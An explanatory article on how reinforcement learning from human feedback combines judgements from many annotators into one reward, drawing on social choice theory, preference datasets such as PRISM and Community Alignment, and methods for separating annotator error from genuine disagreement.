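# Combining Feedback from Many People into One Reward: Crowds, Conflicting Tastes and Feedback Beyond Pairwise Choices

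## How does a machine learn a reward from people's choices?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their behaviour. Developers use it when they cannot write down exactly what they want. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a robot that should scramble an egg. Nobody knows how to express that goal as a function of the robot's sensors, and a robot trained on a rough substitute often satisfies the substitute without achieving the goal. But people can tell a better attempt from a worse one. RLHF uses these judgements to give behaviour a numerical score, called the reward, and trains the system to score highly.

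Most projects employ many people, called annotators, to give the judgements. Annotators make mistakes, and they also want different things. The usual method produces one reward for everybody, so it must resolve their disagreements. Social choice theory is the mathematical study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision, for example by voting, and researchers have applied it to RLHF since about 2023.

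### Collecting comparisons

InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI built shortly before ChatGPT, is the standard example. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) began with GPT-3, which could only continue a text. They hired about 40 contractors, collected good answers to some 13,000 prompts, and trained GPT-3 to imitate those answers. This gave them a starting model that responds to requests.

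The contractors then ranked between four and nine of the model's own answers to each prompt. The researchers broke each ranking into pairs, so a ranking of four gave six pairs and a ranking of nine gave 36. Each pair is a pairwise comparison, which records only which of two outputs is better.

A comparison records which answer a person preferred, but not why. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give a real example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on several language models. A user asked whether the model knew who the South African president is. One model answered "Jacob Zuma". Another named Cyril Ramaphosa, and added that political positions change and that the user should check a recent source. The annotator preferred the second answer. They may have chosen it for the correct name, the caution or just the fuller reply, but the recorded comparison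 would be the same in each case.

### Fitting the reward model

A reward model is a learned function that gives each output a number meant to measure how good people find it. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues took a language model, removed its last layer, and had it output a single number for a prompt and an answer. They fitted it to comparisons of answers to 33,000 prompts. A reward model is useful because, once fitted, it can score answers that no annotator has seen.

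Inferring rewards from choices requires an assumption about how people choose. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is the logistic function of A's reward minus B's reward.

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d)), where d = r(A) − r(B)

The formula gives 50% for a gap of 0, 1 / (1 + 0.368) or 73% for a gap of 1, and 88% for a gap of 2. Christiano and colleagues point out that Elo ratings in chess work the same way, because the difference between two players' ratings estimates how likely one is to beat the other.

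Fitting means choosing rewards that make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The training procedure computes a loss for each comparison and adjusts the model to reduce the total.

loss = −ln P(winner preferred to loser) = ln(1 + e^(−(r(winner) − r(loser))))

If the model's reward for A is 1 higher than for B and an annotator chooses A, the loss is 0.31. If the annotator chooses B, the loss is 1.31. The size of the loss's slope determines how strongly each comparison moves the rewards, and it equals the probability the model assigned to the other choice. So choosing A, the likelier option, widens the gap with a strength of 0.27, and choosing B narrows it with a strength of 0.73.

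The formula uses only the differences between rewards. Adding 100 to every reward changes no prediction, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it by shifting the rewards so that the human-written answers averaged 0.

The model also underestimates how often people err when the gap in reward between two options is large. Its predicted error rate falls towards zero as the gap grows, but annotators press the wrong button at some steady rate however obvious the choice. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed a 10% chance that the person answers at random, so their predicted probability of either choice never exceeds 95%.

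### Training the policy

A policy is the trained system's rule for choosing outputs. For a language model, it is a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. In the last step, the policy generates answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ouyang and colleagues ran this step on 31,000 prompts. Their annotators preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model's answers to those of the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

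Left alone, this step goes wrong. The reward model is an imperfect stand-in for people's opinions, and Liu and colleagues warn that a policy may drift away from the starting model and exploit the reward model's weaknesses without getting any better. Developers therefore subtract a penalty for drift:

objective = average reward − β × KL(policy, starting model)

KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It is the average, over answers that the current policy produces, of the logarithm of how many times more probable each answer has become than it was under the starting model. The number β sets how heavily training penalizes the policy for moving away from the starting model.

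The best policy for this objective multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β) and rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the starting model gives A and B equally often and A's reward is 1 higher, then with β = 1 the trained policy gives A 2.7 times as often as B, which is again 73 to 27. With β = 0.1 it gives A about 22,000 times as often. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) conclude in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* that a small error in combining people's judgements can become a large one in the system's behaviour.

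Some newer methods leave out the separate reward model. The best known is direct preference optimisation, which trains the policy directly on the comparisons. Lambert (2025) explains in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that it solves the same optimisation problem with fewer parts. It therefore makes the same assumptions about people.

### One reward from two different crowds

The loss is a sum over comparisons, each consisting of a prompt, a winning response and a losing response. It doesn't include who made each judgement, so it treats a thousand comparisons from a thousand people the same as a thousand from one person.

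Suppose two crowds of 100 people compare answers A and B, once per person. In the first crowd, each person has a 73% chance of picking A, so the same person might choose differently if asked again. In the second, 73 people would always choose A and 27 would always choose B. The expected count is 73 to 27 in both crowds, so the fitted reward gap is also the same, ln(73/27), or about 0.99. At that gap, the 73 choices of A, each with a force of 0.27, cancel the 27 choices of B, each with a force of 0.73.

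This works well for the first crowd, because its members share one opinion and pooling averages out the noise around it. The second crowd's members actually disagree, and pooling favors the majority. After training with a small β, the 27 people will almost never see the answer they would always have chosen. *What Does Disagreement Mean?* (2026) proves that asking the same annotators again would distinguish the two crowds, but the standard data seldom allow this. For InstructGPT, most comparisons were judged by only one contractor each, because more judgments would have cost too much. When several contractors did judge the same pair, they agreed about 73% of the time, which matches the number above only by coincidence.

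RLHF methods assume that everybody's choices reflect one true reward, apart from noise. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* that the problem starts with this assumption, because if the data come from people who differ, fitting the reward model combines their preferences in an opaque way. The assumption was natural enough at first, when Christiano and colleagues wrote of a single person, "a human overseer", who wanted a simulated robot to do a backflip.

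### Order and intensity

Economists distinguish ordinal preferences, which only rank options, from cardinal preferences, which also measure how much a person prefers one option to another. The Bradley–Terry model turns ordinal pairwise comparisons into a cardinal reward by assuming that the more consistently people choose A, the better A is. This makes some sense for the first crowd, since people waver more between answers that they find nearly equal. In the second crowd, the gap of 0.99 reflects only how many people prefer each answer, not how strongly they prefer it.

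The difference matters if the aim is to do people the most good on average. If the 73 people gain one point each from getting A over B and the 27 lose ten points each, B is better by nearly two points per person, even though A wins the comparison easily. If the 27 lose only one point each, A is better, but the comparisons are identical. Halpern and colleagues show that under the Bradley–Terry model and almost any similar one, which of two answers has the higher average value cannot be determined from win rates alone.

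### Where the merging happens

A developer can combine people's views at three points in the pipeline, and the 73-to-27 example gives a different result at each.

- **In the labels.** Several annotators judge the same pair, and the majority's choice becomes the one recorded answer. The 27 vanish before any training starts. A reward model fitted to this pair alone would then see unanimous support for A and widen the gap without limit. According to Halpern and colleagues, many prominent systems take majority votes in this way and treat the minority's answers as noise.
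- **In the reward.** The pooled fit described above belongs here. The minority still counts, because it holds the gap down to 0.99. A developer could also fit a separate reward for each person or group and combine those, for instance by averaging.
- **In the policy.** The developer keeps the disagreement until the system has to answer. It might then give A in some conversations and B in others. Conitzer and colleagues see a case for this on controversial questions, where any single answer is bound to leave out considerations on one side. Halpern and colleagues describe methods that train a policy directly on the pairwise results, without squeezing them into one score first.

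Merging people's feedback in the labels takes little work, but it is hard to undo if the developer keeps only the majority's answer. Merging it later preserves more information but requires a more complicated system.

### Voting rules

A voting rule turns people's preferences into a collective choice. Stanford's *Aggregation*, a chapter of an online course book, distinguishes social choice functions, which return a winner, from social welfare functions, which return a full ranking. The same votes can produce different winners under different rules. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options. Four voters rank them A, B, C; four rank them A, C, B; nine rank them B, C, A; four rank them C, A, B; and two rank them C, B, A.

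| Rule | What it does with these votes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Borda count | Two points for a first place, one for a second: C gets 25, B 24, A 20 | C, B, A |
| Instant runoff | C has the fewest first places and drops out; A then beats B by 12 to 11 | A, B, C |
| Ranked pairs | A beats B, B beats C and C beats A; the rule ignores the narrowest win, A over B | B, C, A |

Each option wins under one of the rules. The rules rest on different ideas of what a group prefers, and none of the rules is a mistake.

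Fitting a reward model to a divided crowd is also a voting rule, and under idealised conditions it ranks answers by their Borda count. However, RLHF resembles an election only loosely. Dai and Fleisig (2024), in *Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF*, note that an election has a short, fixed list of candidates and that theorists commonly assume every voter submits a full ballot. In RLHF, the possible answers are endless, each annotator sees only a few, and the reward model must score answers that do not exist yet. Dai and Fleisig divide the task into generalisation (predicting judgements of new outputs) and aggregation (combining judgements that conflict), and find that RLHF research had dealt almost exclusively with generalisation.

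### How the question arose

The statistical methods are about a century old. Louis Thurstone, who came from psychophysics (the measurement of sensation), studied paired comparisons in 1927. In 1928 Ernst Zermelo described a model of victories and defeats that is now called the Bradley–Terry model. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952, according to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023). *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023) traces chess ratings back to Zermelo's model.

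Researchers had trained simple agents on human scores and rankings for years before Christiano and colleagues made the approach work with deep neural networks in 2017. Their annotators watched pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and chose the better one. Between half an hour and five hours of human time was enough for most of the Atari games and simulated robots they tried. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) applied the method to text, including the drift penalty, and *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) applied it to writing summaries. InstructGPT and ChatGPT followed in 2022. Lambert now counts RLHF as one part of a longer training process, along with imitation of good answers and reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. RLHF remains the main tool for matters of preference, which a program can't check.

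As chatbots spread, the assumption of a single overseer became less plausible. In 2023 one paper applied the axioms of social choice to RLHF and another found the connection with the Borda count. That December researchers from the two fields met at a workshop in Berkeley, which led to the position paper by Conitzer and colleagues the next year. They argue that developers who take social choice seriously will build fairer systems, get more accurate feedback on factual questions and win broader acceptance. They admit that combining diverse views can produce incoherent results, such as the cycle among A, B and C above, but reply that social choice researchers have studied that problem for decades. Many of their questions arise before the choice of a voting rule, starting with which people should give the feedback.

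## Whose feedback is collected, and on which answers?

Before collecting feedback, a developer has to decide which people to ask and which candidate answers to show them. These choices limit the later steps, which cannot recover preferences that were never collected.

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people want a reply that draws on their faith, and others want a secular one. If the model that writes the candidate replies produces only secular ones, annotators can pick the kindest or the clearest, but they can't show whether they would have preferred a religious one.

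The fitting formula shows why. Suppose the reward is a weighted sum of two features:

r = a × clarity + b × religious content

The Bradley–Terry model uses only reward differences, so b drops out if neither answer has any religious content, and every value of b then fits the data equally well. Liu and colleagues make the more general point that comparisons can identify only the parts of the reward that differ between the compared answers. The fitted model will still score a religious reply, but that score is a guess that ten times as many annotators would not improve.

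The same problem arises when a group is missing from the annotators. A developer can give more weight to the answers of a group that makes up 20% of users and 5% of annotators, but can't do this for a group with no annotators, because there are no answers to weight.

### Who is asked

Early projects collected feedback from few people. Anthropic's public 2022 dataset, HH, has about 169,000 comparisons from 115 annotators, 28 of whom made most of the comparisons.

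Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries for *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* through Prolific, an online platform for paid studies. Each person filled in a survey about their background and values, then held up to six conversations with language models on topics they chose. In the first turn, up to four models from a pool of 21 answered, and the participant scored each answer on a sliding scale. Two subsamples of about 300 people roughly match the British and American censuses on age, gender and ethnicity.

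Kirk and colleagues used these subsamples to test how much the choice of people matters. They let a small group pick one model for everybody, the one its members rated highest on average, and measured how well that model suited the wider population. Smaller groups made worse picks. In the American data, groups of 100 men made worse picks for the population than groups of 100 people drawn from the whole sample. Groups of 100 white people made better picks for the population on average, but non-white people were worse off. Even the most popular model was the favourite only 45% of the times it was among the four on offer.

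PRISM's participants are far from representative of the world's population. All of them spoke English, and *PLURAL* (Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues, 2026) notes that over 65% were white and over 40% came from the US or the UK.

### Which answers people see

Zhang and colleagues had the polling company YouGov recruit 15,000 people, in nationally representative samples of 3,000 each from the US, France, Italy, Brazil and India. The researchers wrote 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with a wedding toast, and each person judged answers to 20 of them.

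Most of the prompts tested one of two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values (religion, family ties, respect for authority) to secular-rational ones. The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (individual autonomy, diversity, a say in decisions). For each prompt, the researchers picked one answer from each end of a dimension and a balanced one between them. Choosing the secular-rational or self-expression answer scored 1, the balanced answer 0.5 and the opposite answer 0. A person's score was the average across prompts.

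People's scores varied widely within every country but differed little between countries. The researchers then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had another model, GPT-4o, score each answer on the same scale. In English, all 21 leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. Only 41% of people's scores fell in the region the models occupied. In Hindi, some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

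The 41% is shaky because the main analysis leaves out every choice of a fourth option that each person also saw, the default answer of Meta's Llama 3.3 model. Americans chose it 61% of the time and Indians 35%. Zhang and colleagues exclude these choices because the default usually leaned the same way as other model answers, which gave people two options of that kind and only one of the opposite kind. That is a fair reason, but the exclusion discards most of the American choices, which were for what models normally produce. With the default included, scores shift towards self-expression, although many people in every country remain on the survival side.

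Individual people's scores are also based on very few choices. Someone who judged 20 prompts saw about 14 on these two dimensions, or seven on each if they were evenly split. Excluding the default choices leaves a typical American with about three per dimension. A person who picked at random among the three other answers would average 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.24, so people choosing at random would still be scattered across the map. The models' scores average over many more prompts, which makes them look more uniform than people. But averaging can't explain why all 21 models lean the same way, which is the finding that matters for collecting feedback.

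### Why independent answers come out alike

Developers usually get candidate answers by running the same model several times on the same prompt, with a setting called temperature that controls how randomly the model picks each word. Each run is independent, so a model that nearly always gives secular advice will probably give it in all four of four runs, in different words. When asked "I'm procrastinating, can we chat?", GPT-4o began all four answers with "Of course!" and asked each time what was on the user's mind.

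Zhang and colleagues measured coverage, the share of prompts for which at least one of four candidates expressed a given value. Average coverage across models was 15% for traditional values and 30% for survival values. If every prompt were alike, 15% coverage would mean that each answer had about a 4% chance of expressing traditional values, since 1 − 0.96⁴ is about 0.15. At that rate, a developer would need 23 independent answers to reach 60% coverage, which is more than people would want to read. Raising the temperature did not reliably help, because it can make the wording more random without making the values more varied.

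Their remedy is negatively correlated sampling, in which including one kind of answer makes another of the same kind less likely. They did this by asking the model to write all four answers at once, with the instruction "Generate four responses that represent diverse values." Coverage of traditional values rose from 15% to 60%, and of survival values from 30% to 53%. The instruction named neither, so the models could already write such answers. For the chat about procrastination, one of GPT-4o's new answers suggested working for just five minutes, and another defended slowing down to enjoy a conversation.

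### What training learns from each kind of sample

To test whether this matters for training, Zhang and colleagues took the opening prompts from PRISM and built three sets of candidates: independent answers from one Llama model, PRISM's original answers from 21 models, and negatively correlated answers from the same Llama model. A GPT-4o judge then simulated an annotator who always prefers one value. They trained models on its choices and used the same judge to compare the trained models' answers with those of the untrained models. A win rate of 50% means that training brought no improvement.

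These are the win rates for the smaller of two Llama models, trained by imitation of the chosen answers and then direct preference optimisation:

| Value the judge preferred | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, negatively correlated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

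Adding 20 more models helped much less than asking one model for variety. The pattern held for the other training methods, but the size of the gain varied a lot. With negatively correlated answers, win rates after fine-tuning ranged from 55% to 96%, and the lowest were for secular-rational values, which the models already favoured. The method did worse in one case, when the researchers only showed the smaller model ten examples of survival-oriented choices. The model then won 43% of the time with negatively correlated examples and 49% with PRISM's originals.

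This experiment used no human preferences. The judge agreed with hand-made labels 86% of the time on one dimension and 78% on the other. Its errors matter less because all three datasets used the same judge and differed only in their candidates. The firmer result is therefore that a model could not learn even two broad, well-known differences in values from independently sampled candidates. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their positive result is weaker, since success on two dimensions does not guarantee success on others.

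*LLMs and the Homogenization of Teaching* (Tan, Nam and colleagues, 2026) later tested negatively correlated sampling and a similar prompting method on newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, by having them write maths problems and comments on essays. The wording became more varied. But problems that require only a calculation fell from 81% to 64% of the total, still above the 49% in a human-written curriculum, and problems that require students to analyse someone's reasoning stayed as rare as before. A general request for diversity may not produce the kind of variety the developer needs, so it seems wise to check that the candidates differ in the ways that matter before paying anyone to judge them.

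### The Community Alignment dataset

Zhang and colleagues used their method to collect a new dataset, Community Alignment, from paid annotators in the same five countries during 2025.

| | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| People | 1,500, born in 75 countries | 3,603, living in 5 countries |
| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Share not in English | 1% | 66% |
| Candidate answers | 21 models, independent in the first turn | One Llama model, mostly negatively correlated |
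| Judgement | A score for each answer | The best of four |
| Median comparisons per person | 19 | 67 |
| People per prompt | One | At least ten for 2,582 prompts |

PRISM covers more countries, but Community Alignment has far more data from each person. Its annotators also explained 44% of their choices in writing, which can help a training method infer the reasons for a choice.

Both datasets, unlike HH, attach an identifier to every judgement, so researchers can tell which judgements came from the same person. Without identifiers, nobody can reweight an underrepresented group, fit separate rewards or check how a model serves different people. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) gives an example with two equally large groups, where 80% of the first and 20% of the second prefer option A. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences correctly predicts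 50% overall but is wrong by 60 percentage points about each group.

Overlapping prompts also help separate disagreement between people from differences between prompts. If ten people judge the same four answers and split seven to three, they disagree about those answers, whereas two people who judge different prompts may choose differently because of the prompts. With only ten people, though, the standard error of a share near one half is 16 percentage points, so an evenly divided population could easily produce a seven-to-three split.

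Collecting several judgements on the same prompt leaves less money for other prompts. Ten judgements on each of 2,582 prompts add up to at least 25,820, about a ninth of the dataset. The same money could have bought one judgement on each of ten times as many prompts. Identifiers also create a privacy risk. PRISM links conversations about religion, abortion or family to a profile of the person who held them. Kirk and colleagues replaced names with codes and forbid users of the data to identify anyone, but they warn that risks remain.

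Zhang and colleagues wanted each country's annotators to mirror its users of generative AI, but their samples were not representative either. In India, 69% of the annotators were men. People over 55 struggled with the software and often needed help by video call. Education was the hardest to balance, partly because the instructions were in English. Among the American annotators, 77% had finished a degree or other post-secondary course, and only 8% had stopped at secondary school or earlier. The researchers also provide a subset of 2,215 people balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but not on education or politics.

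Agarwal and colleagues instead build representative data from the responses of 2,000 people in 20 countries to a long-running face-to-face values survey. Language models turn those responses into about 500,000 invented comparisons, so the people surveyed never saw the answers they are recorded as preferring. In the team's tests, training on Community Alignment brought a model moderately closer to India's cultural profile and no closer to Brazil's, while training on their own data helped in all five countries tested. The test favours their approach because it measures national averages, which leave out the differences within countries, where Zhang and colleagues found most of the variation.

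### Who judges answers for deployed models

Research datasets have documented samples, but the public evidence from 2026 on commercial models comes mainly from journalists, who describe a shift towards professionals. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) reports that platforms such as Mercor place doctors, lawyers and engineers with AI laboratories to teach and grade models. 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a feature on a Chinese news site, reports that Mercor's clients have included OpenAI and Anthropic and that, according to Mercor, about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. One worker in the feature wrote example answers and detailed grading criteria for a company that her managers called only "the client". Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) also describes laid-off office workers, underemployed writers and recent holders of advanced degrees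 doing this work.

Hiring experts makes sense for judging whether a contract is sound, but a law degree doesn't qualify someone to judge whether a grieving stranger would prefer a religious reply. Hiring for expertise also selects for education, the characteristic that Zhang and colleagues found hardest to balance.

Companies also collect judgements from their users. ChatGPT sometimes shows users two answers and asks which is better. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) notes that users are the best judges of answers to their own questions. But their conversations can be private. *Inside 'Project Lily'* (Cox, 2026) describes leaked documents showing that people read ChatGPT users' prompts, some of them sensitive, to improve OpenAI's models.

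Users may also click carelessly, and the company can't easily check. Cai and Li propose drawing the two answers from a stronger and a weaker model, and keeping only the judgements of users who favour the stronger one often enough. This would remove people who click at random, but it could also remove an attentive user who prefers the weaker model's style.

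## When annotators disagree, is it error or a difference in taste?

Carelessness and unusual taste can look alike in any disputed comparison, but they call for opposite treatment. If annotators disagree because they make mistakes, a developer should collect more judgements and average them. If they want different things, more judgements only make it more certain that the majority's preference wins. The developer could then have the system give different people different answers, or look for an answer that both sides accept.

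A third possibility is that many annotators had no preference and clicked on something because the form required an answer. In that case there is no conflict to settle, and the developer may do better to ask a clearer question.

### Three sources of disagreement

*What Does Disagreement Mean?* scores an annotator's response to answers A and B as 1 if they prefer A, −1 if they prefer B and 0 if they have no preference, which includes ties, refusals to judge and pairs they find impossible to compare. A person's lean is the average score they would give if they judged the same pair many times, each time afresh. Someone who picks A nine times in ten and B otherwise has a lean of 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8.

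The crowd's average preference is the mean of everyone's leans. Its persistent disagreement is the variance of the leans, or their average squared distance from that mean. This is 0 if everyone has the same lean, and 1 if half the people always choose A and half always choose B. The no-preference share is the fraction of judgements in which the annotator prefers neither answer. Any other variation when one person judges the same pair repeatedly is momentary noise, such as a slip or wavering over a close call.

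### What anonymous choices leave open

In most datasets, annotators have to choose one of the two options and never see the same pair twice. The paper's main results assume that annotators with no preference are equally likely to choose either option. The share who choose A then equals (1 + average preference) / 2, so it depends only on the average preference.

The two crowds of 100 described earlier both chose A over B by 73 to 27. A third crowd would give the same expected count if 46 people always preferred A and the other 54 didn't care and chose at random. On average, 27 of those 54 would pick A, bringing its total to 73.

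| Crowd | How people choose | Persistent disagreement | No-preference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Everyone has a 73% chance of picking A | 0 | 0% |
| Second | 73 always prefer A, 27 always prefer B | 0.79 | 0% |
| Third | 46 always prefer A, 54 have no preference | 0.25 | 54% |

Giving everyone A suits the third crowd as well as the first, since nobody in it prefers B.

The paper proves that a 73-to-27 split is consistent with any no-preference share up to 54% and, for a given share, any persistent disagreement up to 0.79 minus that share. Collecting more anonymous choices doesn't narrow this range. If two crowds produce the same split, any test that uses only such choices to tell them apart will be wrong about one of them at least half the time.

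People with no preference may not split evenly when forced to choose. Suppose 30% of people prefer A, 30% prefer B and 40% have no preference, but three quarters of the undecided choose A because it is longer. Then A gets 60% of the choices, although the people with a preference are evenly divided. The forced choices therefore don't reveal even the average preference.

### Asking the same person twice

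Asking people the same question more than once can separate persistent disagreement from noise. Let p be one person's chance of choosing A over B, and let m be the average of p over the crowd. Two people disagree if the first chooses A and the second B, or the reverse. One person asked twice disagrees with themselves if they choose A and then B, or B and then A.

two different people disagree: 2m(1 − m)

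one person disagrees with themselves: the average over people of 2p(1 − p)

Subtracting the second from the first leaves 2 × (average of p² − m²), which is twice the variance of p. A person's lean is 2p − 1, so the variance of the leans is four times the variance of p. The difference between the two rates is therefore half the persistent disagreement:

disagreement between people − disagreement with oneself = persistent disagreement / 2

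If half the people in a crowd choose A 90% of the time and the other half choose it 10% of the time, the average chance is 50%, so two random people disagree with probability 2 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.50. Each person gives different answers when asked twice with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1, or 0.18. Doubling the difference of 0.32 gives a persistent disagreement of 0.64. The definition gives the same number, because the leans are 0.8 and −0.8 and their variance is 0.8². If everyone chose A half the time, both rates would be 0.50 and the difference would be zero.

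The paper proposes repeating questions for only a small subset of the data and collecting anonymous choices for the rest. Even so, a precise estimate for a single pair requires many repeated judgments. If 100 people from the crowd above each judged the pair twice, the estimate of 0.18 would have a standard error of about 0.04.

Repeats alone can also mislead. The third crowd has a persistent disagreement of 0.25 because some people want A and others don't care. A developer who saw only that number might build a personalised system even though nobody in the crowd wants B. Letting people abstain reveals the 54% directly. The form needs separate buttons for "equally good" and "can't compare", because a single button would show only the combined total.

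The paper combines the two measurements in a simple rule, which calls for richer feedback if the no-preference share is above a threshold. Otherwise, it calls for personalisation if persistent disagreement is high and averaging the judgements if it is low. The researchers tested the rule on 360 simulated questions, a third of them suited to each action, with the same splits in all three groups. They could do no better than guess using only anonymous choices, but with repeats and abstentions together, the rule reliably selected the right action.

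These tests used only synthetic data generated from the model's own assumptions. They confirm the algebra but can't show whether real annotators fit those assumptions.

### What repeat questions assume

The identity requires a person's two answers to be independent draws with the same underlying lean. Memory breaks this assumption. If a crowd chooses entirely at random, but half its members remember their first choice and repeat it, the rate of self-disagreement falls from 0.50 to 0.25, and the identity gives a persistent disagreement of 0.5 when the true value is 0. A person who changes their mind between sessions causes the opposite error, because the change looks like noise.

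Some of the best data on repeated judgements come from studies of who should receive a donated kidney. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people to choose between two fictional patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks. They swapped the patients' positions and reordered their characteristics to make repeats harder to recognise. Their second study analysed 52 people, who saw each repeated pair twice per session. In one divisive pair, one patient would gain more years of life and the other had waited longer. Participants chose the patient who would gain more years 63% of the time overall, and on average each participant made their own more frequent choice 86% of the time.

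We can apply the identity roughly to these figures. Two different participants would disagree about this pair around 47% of the time, and one participant asked twice would disagree with themselves around 21% of the time. A little over half of the disagreement was therefore persistent, and the study's two other divisive pairs give similar results. Both error and taste contributed substantially to the disagreement.

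Carelessness alone does not explain the noise. In all three divisive pairs, participants took longer when they departed from their usual choice. For one pair, they averaged 13.7 seconds, compared with 9.1 when they made their usual choice. They were also less consistent when their other answers suggested that they valued the two patients about equally, which is roughly what the Bradley–Terry model assumes about a single person.

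*Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger version with 404 people who completed at least three sessions. On average, participants changed their answer to a repeated pair 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the pair. Some gradually relied more on whichever characteristic mattered most to them, perhaps because they were getting tired or because they had worked out what they believed. A developer should ignore changes caused by tiredness and follow those that come from clearer beliefs, but Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone don't show the cause, and recommend also asking people for their reasons.

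There is less evidence about chatbot answers. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people judged the same pairs of answers again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same answer both times in only 68% of 75 comparisons. The researchers found "slightly better" judgements so inconsistent that they tested models only on the "much better" ones. InstructGPT's contractors agreed with one another more often, about 73% of the time, but they judged different material, and ten people are too few for a firm comparison.

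Existing datasets also contain accidental near-repeats, where the same annotator scored similar answers to similar prompts. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) compares these scores and counts a difference of at least 15 points as inconsistent. The typical annotator was routinely inconsistent, so removing a few unreliable people would not solve the problem. This check requires no new data, but small differences in wording may justify some of the changes in score.

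Even a perfect repeat experiment would not fully separate error from taste. An annotator who believes that Jacob Zuma is still South Africa's president will prefer the wrong answer every time, and so will someone who has misread the instructions. Under the identity, both count as persistent disagreement. Consistency is a poor guide to an annotator's reliability, so developers have to look at what people disagree about.

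### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examined two datasets in which several people had judged the same answers. MultiPref has about 10,000 pairs, each judged by four annotators, who could say that one answer was significantly better or slightly better, or that the two were tied. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five annotators scored each answer from 1 to 5. The usual public version of HelpSteer2 leaves out pairs with high disagreement, so the researchers used the full set.

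They called a pair divergent if annotators disagreed about which answer was better, unless every judgement was a tie or a slight preference. This covered 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2. They then read samples of the divergent pairs and listed the likely causes. A pair could have more than one cause, so the columns below add up to more than 100%. The table omits two causes that each affected 5% of pairs or fewer.

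| Likely cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Request with several reasonable readings | 20% | 22% |
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Format, such as lists or headings | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical depth | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |

Zhang, Wang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. Their evidence is suggestive. Three of the researchers independently labelled the causes of disagreement in 50 pairs from each dataset and agreed moderately well, scoring 0.59 and 0.58 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But they inferred these causes by reading the answers, and most answers differ somewhat in length or format, so someone looking for a reason why annotators disagreed will often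 find one. They didn't ask the annotators again, so nobody knows whether those who chose the shorter answer would choose it a second time.

Stronger disagreements are harder to explain as noise. In 11% of MultiPref pairs and 15% of HelpSteer2 pairs, at least one annotator considered the first answer significantly better and at least one considered the second significantly better. Annotators wavering between two nearly equal answers should rarely disagree this strongly.

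Some disagreements arise from ambiguous requests rather than from error or stable taste. For example, one user asked a model to pretend to be a server running PostgreSQL, a database program. One answer described the server's virtues in the first person, and another displayed a command prompt. The request allows both readings, and the same user might want either on different days. Asking what the user meant would help more than learning their tastes.

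Standard reward models handle all of these cases badly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained Bradley–Terry models on each dataset and found that the models scored one answer above the other by about as much on divergent pairs as on pairs where people agreed. This happened even when the training data included every annotator's judgement instead of only the majority's.

The researchers then tried to detect divisive pairs from the size of the reward gap, assuming a small gap signals disagreement. Given one sharply divisive pair and one other pair, the Bradley–Terry models picked out the divisive one 44% to 49% of the time, slightly worse than guessing. Models that predicted a spread of opinion for each answer managed 55% to 65%. Using these models costs less than asking several people about every pair, but they are far too inaccurate to replace it.

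A language model judge doesn't solve the problem either. On MultiPref, the model declared a winner in 74% of pairs on which people disagreed and 73% of pairs on which they agreed when given a standard judging prompt.

### Several acceptable answers

Forcing annotators to choose one answer also hides cases where they would have accepted either. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of when Malaysia became independent. Some people say 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, and others say 1963, when Malaya, Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore formed Malaysia, but a person may accept both.

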